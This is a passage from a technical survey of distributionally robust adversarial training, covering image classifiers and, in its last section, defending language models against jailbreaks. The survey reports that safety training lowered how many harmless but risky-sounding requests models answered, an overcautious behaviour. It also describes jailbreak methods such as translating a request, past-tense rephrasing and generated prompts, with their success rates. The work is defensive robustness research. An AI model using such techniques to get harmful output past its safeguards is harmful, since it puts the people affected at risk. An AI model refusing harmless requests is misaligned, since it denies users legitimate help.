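\mathcal U=\big\{Q:\ \text{some } Q' \text{ satisfies } W_p(\hat P,Q')\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{KL}(Q'\,\|\,Q)\le\gamma\big\}
$$

The worst-case distribution is the training data P̂ after moving mass within a Wasserstein budget ε and then reweighting the result within a Kullback-Leibler budget γ. Moving mass accounts for an attacker who alters inputs, and reweighting accounts for sampling error, since a finite sample always contains too many inputs of some kinds and too few of others. If a tenth of all cat photographs are taken at night but only a twentieth of those in the training data are, the night photographs need twice their present weight. Correcting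 this by moving mass alone would mean turning daytime photographs into night-time ones, pixel by pixel, which would require a far larger budget than any attacker has.

An earlier combined set shows that the division is not quite clean. Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023) point out in *Certified Robust Neural Networks* that the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a finite sample to a continuous distribution is infinite, so reweighting alone cannot reach the true distribution for any finite γ. Transport must first spread each training point over a small neighbourhood.

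The guarantee of Liu and colleagues accordingly sets aside an extra transport allowance σ. With high probability, the adversarial loss on the true distribution at budget ε is at most the worst-case training loss over the combined set with budgets ε + σ and γ. The probability of failure is at most

$$
e^{-n\gamma}\,(4/\delta)^{m}
$$

where δ is a small radius that depends on σ, and m is the number of balls of that radius needed to cover the space of inputs. With 50,000 images and γ = 0.1, this is below 1 only if m log(4/δ) is less than 5,000. Liu and colleagues argue that m is manageable because CIFAR-10 images vary in only about 26 independent directions. But cutting the range in half along each of 26 directions already gives 67 million cells, so the guarantee is probably empty for CIFAR-10 unless the images occupy a tiny part of that space.

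### The effect on robust overfitting

Liu and colleagues perturb each training batch with the adaptive-penalty search of Bui and colleagues. They then find the sample weights that give the highest average loss within the Kullback-Leibler budget, and update the network on the weighted loss. For this direction of the divergence, each weight is proportional to 1/(η − ℓᵢ), where η is a number above the highest loss, so no weight can fall to zero. For the four losses used earlier, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.8, a budget of γ = 0.1 gives weights of about 0.18 for each low-loss sample and 0.47 for the high-loss one, which raises the average loss from 0.6 to 0.95.

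The target is robust overfitting: accuracy under attack on test images usually peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes with four methods, which together separate the effects of transport and reweighting:

| Perturbation | Reweighting | PGD, best version | PGD, final version | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
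| Per input (PGD training) | No | 52.91% | 45.16% | 41.62% |
| Per input (Bennouna) | Yes | 51.23% | 47.32% | 41.99% |
| Distributional (Bui) | No | 53.23% | 46.60% | 42.81% |
| Distributional (Liu) | Yes | 51.95% | 48.58% | 44.06% |

Reweighting roughly halved the decline, from 7.8 to 3.9 percentage points with per-input perturbations and from 6.6 to 3.4 with distributional ones. It also lowered the peak by more than one percentage point in both cases. Someone who keeps the best checkpoint from training would therefore do better without reweighting, at least under PGD. A larger network showed the same pattern.

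Under AutoAttack, switching from per-input to distributional perturbations raised accuracy by 1.2 points, and adding reweighting raised it by another 1.3. Reweighting lowered clean accuracy, however, from 84.8% to 83.3% at γ = 0.1 and 80.4% at γ = 0.2.

### One budget for both steps

Birrell and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, reverse the order and charge both steps to one account:

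$$
D^c(Q\,\|\,P)=\inf_{\eta}\big\{D(\eta\,\|\,P)+C(\eta,Q)\big\}
$$

Here η is a reweighted version of P, D is the penalty for that reweighting, and C is the transport cost from η to Q. The infimum over intermediate distributions η gives the smallest total of D and C. An ambiguity set of radius ρ contains every Q for which this total is at most ρ.

If D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the worst-case loss has a dual formula much like the Wasserstein one:

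$$
\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\,\varphi_\lambda(x_i,y_i)/\lambda}\Big)\Big\}
$$

As before, φ is the maximum, over perturbations, of the loss minus λ times the transport cost, so each sample still needs its own search for a perturbation. An exponential average over samples replaces the plain one, giving more weight to samples with higher φ. λ sets both the penalty for moving an input and the temperature of the weights.

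Suppose that the transport cost is zero within the perturbation budget and infinite beyond it. Moving every input to its worst neighbour then has zero transport cost, so the resulting distribution is in the set and the worst-case loss is at least the adversarial loss. φ is then the adversarial loss on each sample, and the formula becomes the objective of Sow and colleagues plus λρ, with the temperature set by the minimisation rather than by hand.

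Birrell and Ebrahimi added their reweighting to TRADES, MART and Bui's distributional training. They report improvements of 1.9% on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, with little extra computation.

Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, later asked how well a finite sample represents the full problem. They compare the lowest worst-case loss achievable on the sample with the lowest achievable on the true distribution. For transport alone, the probability that the two differ in a given direction by more than 2Dₙ + t is at most

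$$
\exp(-2nt^2/\beta^2)
$$

where β is an upper bound on the loss and Dₙ measures how flexible the model is. With 50,000 samples, a loss of at most 5 and t = 0.05, this probability is about 1 in 22,000. Dₙ shrinks as the sample grows, under suitable conditions, but it may be large for a deep network.

They prove a similar bound for transport combined with reweighting, but the bound covers classification and not regression. These are the first such guarantees for the combination, and the first to cover the soft limits on perturbation size that Bui and colleagues use. The guarantees establish that the training problem approximates the right population problem, but experiments are still needed to determine whether reweighting makes networks harder to attack.

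### What each ingredient contributes

The clearest separation comes from Chiu and Ma (2022), in *Learning Representations Robust to Group Shifts and Adversarial Examples*, who tested group DRO and adversarial training alone and together. On CIFAR-10 they treated each of the ten classes as a group. On CelebA they used the groups formed by hair colour and gender. The table gives accuracy under attack, with budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for CelebA:

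| Training | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.3% | 2.5% | 73.0% | 1.6% |
| Group reweighting only | 31.5% | 19.4% | 36.1% | 5.5% |
| Perturbation only | 79.2% | 51.4% | 95.1% | 37.7% |
| Both | 77.2% | 59.8% | 95.3% | 83.3% |

The 79.2% on CIFAR-10 is above the best RobustBench score at this budget, so the attack was weak and the figure cannot be close to true robustness. The pattern of results is still informative. Perturbation supplied nearly all of the average robustness, and reweighting spread it more evenly across the groups. Reweighting without perturbation left the worst groups with almost no robustness, and on CelebA it halved average accuracy under attack.

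### Generated training images

A generative model can supply new images, which adversarial training then perturbs in the usual way.

Generated images help the classifier even though the generator learns from the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. A likely reason is the distance between the training images and the distribution they came from, which limits how far robustness carries over to new data. A good generator fills in the gaps and may come much closer to that distribution. It also keeps producing images that the classifier has not seen, which makes robust overfitting less likely.

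*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) reports that synthetic images raised accuracy under attack by up to 7.5 percentage points when the budget limited the largest pixel change. Images from diffusion models helped significantly more than images from generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator. The quality of the diffusion model also matters. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a newer one and reached 70.69% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 4.58 points above the previous best, and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, a gain of 8.03 points. Neither result used photographs from outside the dataset, and both gains are several times larger than those from reweighting.

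Training on more synthetic images improves robustness, with diminishing returns. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Contrastive Guided Diffusion Process* (2022), accuracy under AutoAttack was 56.18% with 50,000 synthetic images, 58.62% with 200,000 and 59.74% with a million. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) tests up to 50 million. It also uses the diffusion model's internal features as an extra training signal, which raised one network's accuracy under attack from 67.31% to 67.86% and its clean accuracy from 92.44% to 93.17%.

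*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fits formulas to 238 training runs to predict robustness from the size of the network, the number of images and their quality. According to the formulas, Wang and colleagues had used too large a network for their computing budget, and a better balance matched their result with 20% less computation. The same study produced the network that leads RobustBench with 73.71% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* lists the network of Wang and colleagues in fifth place. Scale alone is unlikely to achieve human robustness, since the formulas predict that current methods would need thousands of years on a leading supercomputer to match it.

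### Distributional Adversarial Training for language models

Chat models face a different kind of attack, in which the attacker looks for any prompt that gets the model to give a harmful answer it should refuse. The prompt need not resemble a particular original. Adversarial training on a fixed list of harmful requests does not cover all such prompts. A model may withstand an elaborate optimised attack but comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense.

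Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, attribute this to two separate errors. The training prompts cover too little of natural language, and the search around each prompt may miss the worst perturbation. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), addresses both:

$$
\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{y\sim D_{\text{harm}},\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_\delta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+\lambda L_{\text{KL}}
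$$

Here y is a harmful response from an existing safety dataset and x is a prompt that could lead to it. An ordinary language model predicts responses from prompts, but a diffusion language model learns the joint distribution of both, so it can also generate varied prompts for a given response. DAT keeps the 16 most effective of 1,000 generated prompts for each harmful behaviour, for a total of 1,600 prompts.

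The inner maximisation then perturbs the embeddings of each prompt. The adversarial loss is low when the model is more likely to produce a refusal than the harmful response. The last term keeps the model's answers to ordinary conversations close to what they were before training.

Hu and colleagues prove that the adversarial loss on generated prompts differs from the loss on real ones by at most 2Mτ, where M bounds the size of the loss and τ is the average total variation distance between the distributions of generated and real prompts for a given response. This supports using a more faithful generator, but it does not certify the trained model. The loss in DAT is unbounded, nobody can measure τ for natural language, and keeping only the most effective prompts changes the distribution in the theorem.

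They tested DAT on 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, and an automated judge decided whether each answer was harmful. Of the five attacks, one optimises a text string, one has another model rewrite the request, one tries many random variations, one samples repeated answers to the original request, and one uses prompts from a diffusion model. The baselines were continuous adversarial training (CAT), which perturbs the embeddings of a fixed set of prompts; LAT, which perturbs internal activations; MixAT, which combines text attacks with embedding perturbations; and circuit breakers, which disrupt the internal representations that lead to harmful answers. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Llama3-8B, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of harmless but risky-sounding requests in the XSTest benchmark that the model answered.

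| Training | Random variations | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts, no perturbation | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

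Circuit breakers used XSTest data in training, so their last figure is not comparable with the others.

Perturbation alone and generated prompts alone each left the model vulnerable to at least one attack on 88% of the behaviours. Combining them reduced this to 36%. On a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, the figure was 18% for DAT, 93% for CAT and 75% for MixAT.

The comparison is biased towards DAT in one respect, because the attack that defeats the baselines generates its prompts the same way DAT generates its training data. DAT and CAT were about equally resistant to the other four attacks on Llama3-8B, and DAT did somewhat better than CAT on three of them on Qwen2.5-14B. An attack that finds natural prompts by a different method would be a fairer test of whether DAT has closed the gap in coverage.

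Both DAT and CAT made Llama3-8B considerably less helpful. The model answered the same share of harmless requests after training with either method, so the generated prompts did not reduce helpfulness further.

Hu and colleagues also varied the number and effectiveness of the generated prompts. As the number per behaviour rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of the diffusion attack on Llama3-8B fell from 54% to 22%. The prompts' effectiveness mattered more than their number. Training on the 16 most effective prompts gave the 22% success rate, while training on the 16 least effective gave 61%, which was worse than training on a single effective prompt.
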